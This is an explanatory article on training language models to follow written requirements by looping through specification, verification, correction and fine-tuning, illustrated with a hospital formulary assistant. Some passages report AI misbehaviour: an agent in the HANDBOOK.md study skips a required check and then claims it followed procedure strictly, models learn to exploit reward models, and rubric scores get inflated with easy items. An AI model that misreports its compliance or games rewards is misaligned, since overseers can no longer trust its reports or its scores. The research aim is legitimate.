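# Training language models to meet a written requirement: specifying, verifying, correcting and fine-tuning in a loop

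## What the loop does and where it comes from

Developers can train a language model to meet a requirement written in ordinary language, such as "cite only the documents provided", by running a loop. They turn the requirement into a form that a program or a judge can check, have the model answer many prompts, check the answers, repair or discard the failures, and train the model on what remains. Then they start again with the improved model. Ball (2025) named the practice "capability engineering" in *CAPE*, but most of its parts are older than the name and come from work on mathematical reasoning, harmless answers and instruction following.

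The loop is meant for a capable model that follows a specific rule most of the time, but not reliably. In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents (models that act through tools such as email and calendars) on 65 simulated office tasks, each with its own company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Programs checked whether the agents had taken the required actions and avoided the forbidden ones. The best of thirty model configurations, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, satisfied every criterion in 36.2% of trials. Allowing one missed criterion roughly doubled the leaders' scores, so the agents were doing most of the job, but the criteria they missed were often the important ones. Under one handbook, staff were not to send a request to an insurer if the patient's lab result was more than six months old. The result was one day too old, and the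 date was in the file's name. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request without opening the file, then reported that it had followed the procedure strictly.

That setting is demanding, with long documents and dozens of tool calls, but models also fail to follow much shorter rules. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found that changing a word limit from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many test cases fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. The models could solve nearly all the tasks in at least one of several attempts, but still made mistakes on repeats and small variations. Much of the difficulty was in visual perception, so the results are evidence about general reliability more than about following rules.

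A hospital might require an assistant that answers doctors' questions to recommend only drugs on the hospital's approved list, the formulary, and to explain relevant contraindications, the reasons a particular patient should not take a drug. Code can check the first requirement by finding the drugs an answer recommends and looking each one up, though it must exclude drugs the answer mentions only to advise against them. Checking the second takes judgement, because an answer can mention contraindications without explaining them, for example by saying only that "some patients should not take this medicine".

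*Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) makes the same distinction, separating hard constraints such as length and format, which code checks, from soft ones such as style, which a language model judges. The distinction also seems to matter for how well instructions work. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited a conversational agent against its own instructions. Countable rules, such as a two-sentence cap on replies, changed the agent's behaviour much more than rules about manner did, though neither kind produced full compliance. When told to ask gently challenging questions, the agent challenged people in 1.2% of its turns. If the hospital assistant behaves similarly, the clause about contraindications will be the harder one to check, and instructions alone will do the least to secure compliance with it.

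### One round, step by step

A specification is the requirement after someone has rewritten it so that an output can pass or fail. It can be an executable policy, which is code that returns pass or fail, or a rubric, which is a list of criteria in ordinary language that a person or a model judges one by one. The hospital needs one of each. Whatever applies the specification to an output is the verifier. With those terms, and following the algorithm in *CAPE*, the loop runs like this:

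1. Specify: write the executable policy for the formulary and the rubric for contraindications.
2. Generate: give the model a doctor's question and collect its answer.
3. Verify: apply the specification. An answer that passes goes into the accepted set.
4. Correct: change a failed answer so that it meets the specification.
5. Verify again: apply the same specification to the corrected answer. If it passes, it joins the accepted set, paired with the original question. If it fails, discard it.
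6. Fine-tune: once every question has gone through steps 2 to 5, train the model on the accepted set and return to step 2 with the new model.

Steps 2 to 6 make up one round. The specification stays outside the round and changes only when the requirement changes or someone finds an error in the specification.

How well step 4 works depends on the verdict from step 3. If the verdict is only "fail", the corrector has to guess what to fix. In Ball's scheme, the verdict names the rule that failed, the expected value and the value found, for instance 7.095 and 7.1 in a call to a calculator. A program can then correct the number without a model. The verdict on an off-list drug is nearly as exact, but choosing a replacement takes medical knowledge. For the contraindications, the verdict is a sentence, such as "does not mention the patient's ulcer", and a model has to rewrite the passage.

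Step 5 is needed because correcting one violation can introduce another. Suppose a doctor asks about knee pain in a patient with an active stomach ulcer, and the assistant suggests capsaicin cream, which this hospital does not stock. A corrector replaces it with naproxen, which is on the hospital's list. The answer now passes the formulary check, but it breaks the other clause because it recommends a drug that a patient with an active ulcer should not take and doesn't mention the ulcer. Only a second check against the whole specification will catch the new violation.

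Training makes every accepted answer more likely, including bad ones that the verifier wrongly accepted. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, says that a verifier "is not an oracle". The loop therefore trains a model to satisfy the verifier, which serves the requirement only as far as the verifier's judgments match it.

### Three ways to train on the results

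CAPE uses supervised fine-tuning, the simplest method. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the model becomes more likely to produce each accepted answer when given its question. Training uses only examples of what to do, so a failed answer contributes nothing unless it has been corrected.

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The usual version is DPO, from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Before DPO, developers fitted a separate reward model to people's choices and then ran reinforcement learning against that model's scores. DPO achieves the same goal with one simple loss function in place of both steps. The loop produces suitable pairs as a by-product, since each failed answer that someone has successfully corrected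 can be paired with its correction.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, the verifier scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely, without anyone supplying a good answer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a variant called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), where "policy" means the model being trained. GRPO samples a group of answers to one question and compares each answer's score with the group's average. If four of sixteen answers pass, training makes those four more likely and the other twelve less likely. The average replaces the second network that PPO, an older algorithm, trains to estimate how well the model should be doing.

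When all sixteen answers pass, or all sixteen fail, GRPO has nothing to compare, and Gupta and Joshi note that such groups give no training signal. An assistant that never finds an approved drug for some rare condition will therefore learn nothing about that condition from GRPO, however many rounds it runs. Supervised fine-tuning or DPO could still train the assistant on a corrected answer.

### Why train, when one can prompt or filter?

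Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO all change the model's weights, so the change persists in later conversations. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged and puts the formulary rule in the instructions, which the model processes afresh each time along with the rest of its input. Panavas and colleagues conclude from the failed trials that a handbook affects current models like one more retrieved document, and that its influence fades over turns and tool calls even when the model can find and quote the rule. Raising the reasoning effort helped some models slightly and made one worse.

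Filtering doesn't change the weights either. A runtime check is a verifier that examines each answer while the model is in use and, if the answer fails, blocks it or asks for another. Ball objects that such systems "filter without teaching": after a hundred blocked answers, the model is as likely to name an off-list drug as before, and each new attempt takes time and computation.

The complaint is fair, because training only makes violations less likely, whereas a filter acts on every answer. Ball accepts that filters are necessary, and Panavas and colleagues recommend enforcing hard rules outside the model, with code that stops forbidden actions. They tested no trained alternative, though, so their results show how far prompting falls short but not how much training would help. Ball's own comparison puts formulary violations at 12.3% with prompting and 1.1% after the loop. Doing both is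 probably sensible for the hospital. Looking a drug up in a list takes almost no effort, so the formulary check should run on every answer whatever the training achieves, and training then reduces how often the check finds a violation. Training has more to offer on the clause about contraindications, which can't be checked so easily.

### Where the parts came from

The basic cycle for language models goes back to 2022, when Zelikman, Wu and colleagues published *STaR*. They wanted a model to write out its reasoning before answering, without paying people to write thousands of examples. They started with about ten worked examples and a set of questions with known answers. The model wrote reasoning for each question, and they fine-tuned on the reasoning that ended in the right answer, then repeated the process. In each round, the latest model generated the data, but they fine-tuned the original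 model on it to avoid overfitting.

On its own, this method stalled because the model learned nothing from questions it never got right. So the researchers showed it the correct answer as a hint, asked for the reasoning again, kept the new reasoning if it led to that answer, and removed the hint from the training example. The method therefore already included correction and a second check. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, their six-billion-parameter model scored 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times its size. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) say the STaR recipe is still the backbone of training models on their own reasoning.

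STaR needs an answer key, though, and no hospital has one for everything a doctor might ask. It also checks only the final answer, so it accepts bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the answer key with about ten written principles. In their example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers ask the model to criticise its reply, and it responds that this invades the neighbour's privacy. They then ask it to rewrite the reply accordingly. They repeated this process with randomly drawn principles and fine-tuned on the final versions. Next, a model compared pairs of answers using the principles, and the researchers used its choices to train a preference model, which supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. The method introduced rules in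 plain language and correction without a known right answer. However, the fine-tuning stage had no pass-or-fail check on revisions, so the last version went into the training data as it stood.

Strict checking came back with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named in *Tülu 3*. They kept the usual reinforcement learning set-up but replaced the learned reward model with a checking function that gives ten points if the answer passes and zero if not. They describe RLVR as a simplified form of STaR-style bootstrapping. About half of their 30,000 prompts were mathematics problems with known answers, and the other half were instructions with constraints that a program could check. The gains were modest. Their smallest model went from 84.3% to 87.6% on school mathematics problems and from 81.1% to 82.4% on a test of exact instruction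 following.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the method popular. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a first version, R1-Zero, without prior supervised fine-tuning, using GRPO and simple rules that rewarded correct answers and the right format. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. For reasoning tasks, the developers avoided learned reward models because they had seen models learn to exploit them. Training for the released R1 also included supervised fine-tuning on filtered outputs, and learned reward models for general questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, RLVR now underlies most open reasoning models. RLVR drops the correction step, since a failed answer earns no reward and nobody repairs it.

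In December 2025, CAPE put the existing pieces into an explicit sequence of specify, verify, correct and train. Ball argues that RLVR needs a reference answer for each training example, whereas a hospital can write its formulary rule once and apply it to ten thousand questions. This is true of the mathematics but much less true of the instruction-following half of *Tülu 3*, where Lambert and colleagues wrote one checking function per type of constraint and used it across many prompts. Earlier work already had reusable checks and rechecked corrected answers. CAPE adds a way of joining them, in which the verdict identifies the rule an answer broke, the correction targets that violation, and the corrected answer must pass the same specification before it is used for training. When the hospital drops a drug from its list, someone has to edit the specification and run the loop again, and the model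 will keep recommending the old drug until that run finishes.

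## Writing the requirement as code

Code can check the hospital's clause about the formulary but not the one about contraindications, so whoever writes the specification has to separate them first. Splitting a sentence can also require rewording its parts so that each makes sense alone. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, give the example of a rule that nurses may read prescriptions, "but they are not allowed to change them". Here the writer has to replace "they" with "nurses" and "them" with "prescriptions" in the second half.

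Then the writer has to specify the context. "On the formulary" leaves open which version of the list applies, whether a brand name counts as the drug it contains, and whether a patient who already takes an off-list drug may stay on it. A pharmacist settles such questions case by case, but the writer of the code has to answer them in advance. Ball thinks most requirements become checkable in this way. "Good customer service" is generally a matter of opinion, but a particular company can break it down into rules such as acknowledging the customer's problem before offering a solution, or never promising a date without checking availability.

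Rewriting a requirement can also change its meaning. In another of Ball's examples, "well-supported claim" becomes a rule that every factual statement must cite one of the provided documents. Code can check for the citation, but a statement can cite a document that doesn't support it. The check would then pass an answer that the people responsible would reject, even though the code has no bug.

Once the context is fixed, the writer names the parts of an answer that the clause refers to. For the formulary, these are the drugs and whether the answer recommends each one. The writer then states the clause as a predicate over those parts, which is an expression that comes out true or false. A first draft might be:

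```
pass if all(d.name in formulary
            for d in answer.drugs
            if d.role == "recommended")
```

The role field leaves out drugs that the answer only advises against. But suppose a doctor asks about a patient's heartburn and the assistant replies "start a proton-pump inhibitor". That is a class of drugs, and the hospital may stock only one or two of them. The answer names no particular drug, so the list of drugs is empty. The answer therefore passes, because in logic any statement about every member of an empty list is true.

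Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, guard against the same trap in rules that block risky actions by AI agents. One of their rules checks every destination of an outgoing message, so a message with no destination value would satisfy it. They added a rule that blocks the action when the value is missing. The formulary check needs a similar repair:

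```
for each t in answer.treatments:
    if t.role == "recommended" and t.is_drug:
        if t.name is missing:        fail "no specific drug named"
        if t.name not in formulary:  fail "off-list drug: " + t.name
pass
```

Advice to lose weight still passes, because it doesn't recommend a drug. However, the new draft treats recommending a class of drugs as a violation, which the hospital never decided. A pharmacist might disagree, so the programmer should ask.

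Another option is to allow a third verdict. In *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a check returns "unknown" when it lacks a value it needs, and the model continues. This makes sense while the model is still working, because the missing value may still appear. In a training loop the answer is already complete, so one with an unknown verdict should be left out of the accepted set.

### How CAPE represents answers and rules

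The pseudocode takes for granted that something has already turned the assistant's prose into fields such as `t.name` and `t.role`. In CAPE a language model does this. It parses each answer into a structure that Ball calls a PredicateGraph, and the rules refer only to that structure. Ball lists six kinds of element, each with an example of a rule that uses it:

| Element | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
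| Entities | Every medication must appear in the formulary |
| Claims | Every factual claim needs a citation |
| Operations | The number passed to a tool must equal the number the model computed |
| Tool calls | No tool call without reasoning before it |
| Citations | Every citation must point to a provided document |
| Code blocks | No calls to `eval()` or `exec()`, which run text as code |

The hospital's drugs are entities. If the parser misses a drug or gives it the wrong role, the rule will return a wrong verdict even if the rule is well written.

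Programmers write the rules in the CAPE Policy Language, or CPL, which is deliberately small. It has arithmetic, comparisons, "and", "or" and "not", the quantifiers `any()` and `all()`, totals such as `count()` and `max()`, and a few ways of picking items from a list. It is not Turing-complete, so it can't express every computation an ordinary programming language can, but every check is certain to finish and the same parse always gets the same verdict. Both properties help in a loop that applies each rule to tens of thousands of answers without supervision.

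The operators Ball lists don't include recursion, where a rule refers to itself, and some requirements need it. Palumbo and colleagues want to stop an agent from emailing secrets to outsiders after it has read an untrusted document. The document may influence a message, which influences a tool call, which influences the email, and the chain can have any length. Under their rule, an event is therefore tainted if it depends on another tainted event. They write the rule in Datalog, a language from database research that allows recursion but whose programs always finish when the set of facts is finite. The formulary rule doesn't need recursion because it applies to one answer at a time.

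CAPE also needs a way to handle rules that conflict, so Ball sorts them into three tiers:

- T1, objective correctness, covers arithmetic, citations and factual accuracy. No other rule can override these.
- T2, safety and governance, covers what an organisation or regulator demands, including formularies and the protection of personal data. These rules can't override T1.
- T3, structural preferences, covers habits that tend to go with good answers, such as reasoning before concluding. Rules in T1 and T2 can override them.

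If a T3 rule calls for long explanations and a T2 rule limits the length for regulatory reasons, the limit wins. Within a tier, the rule with the higher priority number wins, and if the priorities are equal, alphabetical order of the rules' names decides.

Ball says that this leaves "no judgment calls", which is true when an answer is checked, but assigning the tiers and priorities beforehand takes judgment. Suppose the hospital also caps answers at 150 words, and a patient has so many contraindications that no answer can explain them all within the cap. If both rules are in T2 with equal priority, the scheme breaks the tie by name, so renaming a rule could change which one gives way. The result would be repeatable but have nothing to do with patients. Anyone who uses such a scheme should look for pairs of rules that can clash and set their priorities by hand.

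### Testing checkers against test cases

Writing checks by hand is slow, so several groups have language models write them, and then need to find out whether the code matches the written requirement. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play with Execution Feedback*, check this without human review. Their method, AutoIF, starts with a small set of handwritten instructions, each with one constraint, and has a language model add variations. For each instruction, the model then writes several checking functions and several test cases. AutoIF keeps a function only if it runs and gets more than half of the test cases right, and keeps a test case only if more than half of the functions get it right.

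This removes one-off bugs, but it can leave in place a mistake that most of the functions share. Suppose an instruction sets a limit of 50 words, and the person who wrote it counts "follow-up" as two words while most of the functions count it as one. Most of the functions would fail a test case that exposed the difference, so AutoIF would discard the test case and keep the functions.

AutoIF therefore adds a second filter, back-translation. The same language model describes each surviving function as an instruction. Another model, trained to judge how two sentences relate, compares this description with the original instruction, and AutoIF drops the instruction if the two contradict each other. Faulty functions can still pass this filter. For example, one instruction in the paper requires at least one word ending in "-ing". A sloppy function might look for the letters "ing" anywhere and accept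 "kingdom". Its description, "include the letters 'ing'", follows from the original instruction, so the two don't contradict each other. The same is true of any check that is merely too loose. An overly strict check can also pass, because a stricter instruction need not contradict a looser one.

An instruction can have a correct checker and still make no sense for the question it is attached to. Dong and colleagues attach their instructions to real users' questions, so a request for a news article may end up with a two-word limit. They have a model score how well the instruction, question and response fit together on a scale of 1 to 10, and discard anything below 8.

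IFEval is a standard test whose instructions a program can check. After training on data from AutoIF, LLaMA3-70B followed 90.4% of IFEval's instructions under the more lenient scoring, and Qwen2-72B followed 88.0%. The checkers were evidently good enough to train on, but these scores don't measure how often the checkers were wrong.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy test the code itself. Their tool, Prose2Policy, translates rules about who may access what into Rego, the language of a widely used program that grants or refuses requests. A language model first extracts up to six components from each rule: the decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose. The tool compares these with a schema, the organisation's list of valid values, which can catch a job title or database that the model has invented. If the subject, action or resource is missing, the tool stops and notifies the administrator.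 Otherwise the model writes the code and a style checker flags style problems. The tool then compiles the code and runs positive tests (requests the rule should allow) and negative tests (requests it should refuse).

The tool accepted 389 of 485 statements from an existing dataset as clear access rules, and 371 of those, or 95.3%, compiled. Of the compiled rules, 98.9% passed their negative tests and 82.2% passed their positive ones. Passing the negative tests is limited evidence that a rule is correct, because the generated code refuses every request it doesn't explicitly allow, so a broken rule that allows nothing would pass them all.

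The positive tests are more demanding, and 66 rules failed them. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy mostly attribute these failures to the tests, which handle nested conditions and times of day poorly. Some evidence supports this, since the positive pass rate fell to 62.1% when fixed rules rather than a language model generated the tests. But a pass rate alone can't show whether the tests or the code are at fault, so someone would have to read the 66 rules.

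Passing the tests is not conclusive either, because the tool derives them from the same six components as the code. If the extraction step omits "during business hours", neither the code nor the tests will check the time of day, and every test will pass. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge the risk of correlated errors and plan to have separate models or people write the tests. For the formulary rule, a pharmacist could write twenty example answers before seeing any code, including some that should pass and some that should fail.

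### Tracing clauses and translating back

Palumbo and colleagues tried a more thorough procedure on the rulebook of a simulated airline, where AI agents book and cancel flights for customers. A language model first splits the rulebook into numbered requirements with one condition each. It then writes Datalog rules and labels each with the number of the requirement it came from. A program can list the requirements that have no rule and the rules that have no requirement, but it can't check whether a rule states its requirement correctly.

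The procedure checks the rules by back-translation. A model describes each rule in English, seeing the rule and its number but not the original sentence. If it could see the sentence, it might read the intended meaning into an ambiguous rule. The procedure also compares the rules with records of real runs, because a rule that looks for a field under the wrong name will never fire or raise an error.

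In the last step, a language model judge reads the rulebook and the conversation at each recorded decision and gives its own verdict on the agent's action. The translator revises the rules until their verdicts match the judge's on every decision, except where the judge is found to be wrong.

Palumbo and colleagues ran the whole procedure five times and tested each resulting translation by having agents work under its rules on three new tasks, with five attempts at each. The agents succeeded in all 15 attempts under handwritten rules. Under the five translations, they succeeded in 89.3% of attempts on average, ranging from 66.7% to 100%, although every translation had matched the judge on all the recorded decisions.

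Seven of the eight failures were blocked cancellations in a single task. The rulebook offers several grounds for cancelling a flight, such as a business-class ticket or a booking made within the last 24 hours. Travel insurance is another, and it is the only one for which the customer's reason matters. The faulty translations required an acceptable reason, or a confirmation in the customer's latest message, for every cancellation. The main mistake was in how the rules combined the conditions, which is easy to miss when checking rules against sentences one at a time.

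The trouble in this case was the examples. The recorded runs contained three attempts to cancel, and the judge ruled against all three, so a rule that forbade every cancellation would have matched its rulings perfectly. One legitimate cancellation in the records could have exposed the fault. A different judge would probably have made no difference here, although the judge and the translator were the same model, and Palumbo and colleagues warn that a misreading they shared would produce no disagreement. An overly strict formulary rule could also go undetected if the pharmacist supplied only bad answers, and the loop would then discard or "correct" good ones.

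### Proving that the code matches a formal statement

Bhat and colleagues go further than tests and use proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. They start with a written rulebook, in which one rule says that a refund must go to the original payment method or a gift card. For each rule, a language model writes a formal specification (a mathematical statement of the rule), a function that checks whether the rule is met, and a proof that the function returns true exactly when the specification holds. If Lean rejects the proof, the model tries again.

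Unlike a set of test cases, the proof covers every input, including the empty list, which the first draft of the formulary check handled wrongly. But it shows only that the code matches the formal specification. If the specification wrongly says that an empty list passes, Lean will still accept a proof that the code matches it. A person therefore has to compare the formal specification with the English sentence, which is a smaller job than reading all the code. Bhat and colleagues had someone do this for the 20 rules of a simulated phone company. The reader found no mismatches, but 20 rules are too few to rule out an error rate of one in ten.

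A model was tested on 114 customer-service tasks for the phone company, with the checks giving it feedback as it worked. It completed 32.2% of the tasks without checks, 87.7% with Python checks that people had validated by hand, and 83.8% with the automatically translated Lean checks. Judging only by task success, automatic translation came close to careful human work on this rulebook. Generating the checks for the phone company cost about $2, so the main expense is the time of the person who reads the formal specifications.

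The same experiments showed that the rulebook was incomplete, a problem that neither proofs nor back-translation can address. Checks based on the rulebook alone raised task success only to 42.1%. Bhat and colleagues then ran the model on ten separate development tasks, looked for rules that the benchmark enforced but the text omitted or misstated, and added them to the rulebook. Success rose to 71.1%, the largest single gain. In one case, the rulebook allowed a customer to add "at most 2GB" of data but the benchmark required exactly 2GB, so code that followed the text faithfully would get this wrong.

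A real phone company might be happy with "at most", and the revised rules may partly describe the quirks of the benchmark, but the method still applies to the hospital. Before training, a pharmacist can read a sample of the answers that passed the formulary check and judge whether each is acceptable. If an answer is unacceptable and the code matches the written requirement, the requirement needs to change.

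Vague text causes a different problem, because the code generator has to decide what it means. In a benchmark of agent safety, one of the failures to avoid was calling tools before obtaining the necessary information, and the generator interpreted "necessary" cautiously. The share of safe outcomes rose from 48.8% to 58.3%, while helpfulness on tasks that the agent could have completed safely fell from 98.2% to 95.4%. That trade-off may well be worthwhile, but it depended on the generator's interpretation of one word.

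### What agreement between annotators can show

Ball offers another kind of evidence that requirements can become code. Five annotators assessed 500 model outputs under three conditions. First, they answered an abstract question, "Is this good medical advice?" Second, they were given context and judged whether the output recommended only formulary drugs and flagged contraindications. Third, they ran an executable policy written in CPL and reported any violation. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.42 for the abstract question, 0.73 with context and 0.98 with the executable policy.

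Kappa measures how far annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the share of pairs of annotators who give the same answer, averaged over the outputs. Pₑ is the share that would match if everyone answered at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. If annotators say yes half of the time, random answers match half of the time, so observed agreement of 80% gives a kappa of 0.6. If they say yes 90% of the time, random answers match 82% of the time, and the same 80% gives a kappa slightly below zero.

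Ball also gives percentage agreements of 63.2%, 84.7% and 98.9%. These can't be the shares of annotator pairs that gave the same answer to a yes-or-no question, because 63.2% would then give a kappa of at most 0.26, not 0.42. The annotators may have had more than two answers to choose from, or the percentages may measure something else, such as the share of outputs on which all five agreed.

Ball concludes from the three kappas that most requirements are "subjective in general, objective once context is fixed". The 0.98 doesn't support this conclusion, because CPL is deterministic. Five people who run the same program on the same parse will get the same verdict, and they can disagree only if someone misreports it. They would agree just as well if the program failed every answer with an odd number of words, or if it checked only that the word "contraindication" appeared somewhere, which is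 much less than the hospital asked for. The 0.98 therefore shows only that the verdict is repeatable, which doesn't make it right. The same objection applies to Ball's comparison of models, which agreed 99.7% of the time when they evaluated CAPE's executable policies and 67% when they wrote critiques based on general principles.

The rise from 0.42 to 0.73 is better evidence, because people judged the outputs themselves in both conditions. It suggests that people answer a specific question more consistently than a general one, which is a good reason to fix the context before writing any code. But the annotators may have agreed more because Ball's specific question asked them to judge fewer things. An answer can recommend a listed drug and flag its contraindications but still be bad medical advice because it gives ten times the right dose.

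In a better test, clinicians who hadn't seen the program's verdicts would judge whether each answer met the hospital's requirement, and the researchers would compare their judgments with the program's. If the clinicians agreed well with one another but poorly with the program, the fault would be in the specification or the parser, and the hospital shouldn't train on the program's verdicts, even if they were the same on every run.

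## Writing a rubric where code cannot judge

The clause about contraindications needs a rubric, because only a reader can tell whether an answer explains why a patient with an active stomach ulcer should not take naproxen. The reader's judgement can still be right or wrong. Ball points out that some properties take understanding to check but still have a right answer, such as whether a step in a proof is valid. For beauty, humour and originality, where people can disagree without anyone being wrong, Ball recommends training on people's preferences instead.

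Rubrics come from education. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall grade, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions such as accuracy and clarity, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions. Atomic rubrics suit the loop best because a failed question shows the corrector what to fix.

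Each criterion in such a rubric has a weight, which reflects its importance, and a sign. A positive criterion describes something the answer should do, and a negative one describes something it should avoid. The usual score is:

score = (weights of positive criteria met + absolute weights of negative criteria avoided) / sum of all absolute weights

Suppose the assistant recommends a drug on the formulary and explains the contraindication but forgets the dose:

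| Criterion | Weight | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the contraindication that applies to this patient | +5 | met | 5 |
| Gives the dose | +3 | missed | 0 |
| Recommends a drug off the list | −4 | avoided | 4 |

The score is 9/12, or 0.75.

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, uses another formula. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), it adds up the points for every criterion that applies, including the negative ones, divides by the total of the positive weights alone, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. The same answer scores 5/8, or 0.625. The formulas differ more on an answer that only says "please ask a pharmacist", which scores 0 on HealthBench's formula but 4/12 on the first formula, because the first gives credit for not recommending a bad drug.

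The choice of formula matters less for reinforcement learning than for supervised fine-tuning. Before clipping, each score is a linear function of the other, so both rank the answers to a question identically. GRPO also divides by the spread of the scores in a group, so it would treat the two alike. Clipping removes some distinctions between bad answers. For example, an answer that gives an off-list drug with a dose scores (3 − 4)/8, which becomes 0, the same as the empty reply. In supervised fine-tuning, someone has to choose a passing score, so the formula can determine whether an answer passes. A threshold of 0.7 would accept the example answer under the first formula and reject it under HealthBench's.

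### When one failure should decide the verdict

An answer scores 7/12, or 0.58, if it gives the dose and stays on the list but never mentions the ulcer. If the rubric adds ten minor criteria worth one point each, such as a reminder to take the drug with food, this dangerous answer scores 17/22, or 0.77, when it meets them all. The answer that explains the contraindication but misses the dose and the minor points scores 9/22, or 0.41.

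*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same weakness in real medical rubrics. The researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescored them. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the average score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Models trained on such summed scores learn to make up for missing essential content by adding easy items.

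Raising the weight of the contraindication criterion can help, but it guarantees the right order only if that weight exceeds all the others combined. Two criteria can't both meet that condition, and the hospital has at least two that matter this much.

The alternative is a veto. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (RLR3; Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) marks each criterion as essential or additional. The whole score becomes zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more essential criteria. Otherwise the score is the weighted sum, so additional criteria affect the ranking only among answers that avoid the veto. If the hospital made the contraindication and the formulary essential, the answer that ignores the ulcer would drop from 0.77 to 0. *RUBAS* (2026) uses a narrower veto for AI agents, in which breaking a non-negotiable criterion gives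 one dimension of the score a penalty value and leaves the other dimensions unchanged.

A criterion can be a veto even if code can't check it. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) sorts criteria into hard rules, whose violation makes an answer unacceptable, and principles, which an answer can satisfy to a degree. It treats how a criterion is checked as a separate question, so the contraindication criterion can be a hard rule even though only a reader can judge it.

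Vetoes make the judge's mistakes more harmful. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that an answer meets, and its errors are independent, an answer that meets all four essential criteria will get zero about 19% of the time. Vetoes can also leave GRPO with no differences in score to learn from, because every answer to a hard question may score zero.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tries a compromise in which a model sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical protocol, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. An answer receives a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a named failure, such as delaying urgent care. On physicians' criteria kept out of training, models trained this way scored 36.8 and those trained with the plain weighted sum scored 26.0, both below the untrained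 model's 54.1. Putting all the criteria into one group did equally well on that measure, but in about two thirds of the sets of sampled answers, every answer then received the same reward. Giving partial credit within groups scored 36.3, so the benefit seems to come more from judging related criteria together than from strictness.

Criteria can also depend on one another. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) points out that a plain checklist ignores these dependencies, and links criteria in a graph to account for them. The hospital's rubric, for example, awards three points for a dose even if the patient must not take that drug. In a rubric of three lines, it is easier to reword the criterion as "gives the correct dose of a drug that this patient can take" than to build a graph.

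### Rubrics as Rewards

Most medical questions lack the automatic check that RLVR needs. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, July 2025) tested whether a rubric could replace that check. The team collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, each with a reference answer. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics from those answers, and o3-mini wrote the science ones. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria per question, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then gave 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini scored them against the rubric, and GRPO trained Qwen on the scores.

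"Rubrics as Rewards" compared two ways of scoring. In explicit aggregation, the judge decides each criterion separately and a formula adds up the weights of those the answer meets (1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall). In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and rates the answer from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation did best overall. Compared with training on a judge's ratings without a rubric, it gave relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and also graded HealthBench, so part of the 31% may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but doesn't have this problem.

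A smaller experiment, with 3,500 training questions from HealthBench, shows how much the reference answers contributed. These are the trained models' scores on 1,000 other HealthBench questions:

| What the judge used | Without reference answers | With reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| An overall rating | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer and no rubric helped almost as much as giving it a rubric written without a reference answer. A rubric therefore seems to work partly by passing on what the reference answer contains. Rubrics written by physicians gave 34.8%, close to the best model-written ones. When models wrote rubrics without reference answers, the result ranged only from 31.1% to 34.2%, depending on the model. For the hospital, a few hundred good answers from pharmacists may help more than a stronger model to write the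 criteria.

However, reference answers can be wrong or too narrow. One question in the medical set asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents, and the rubric makes that amount an essential criterion, so an answer that argued for a different safe amount would lose the points.

The weights mattered little. Models trained with the full rubric scored 37.2%, those trained without the importance labels scored 38.8%, and those trained on the essential criteria alone scored 34.9%. Differences of a point or two may be chance, but these scores show no sign that careful weighting helps. Covering more criteria seems to matter more. None of these variants had a veto, so we can infer little from them about whether to mark some criteria as decisive.

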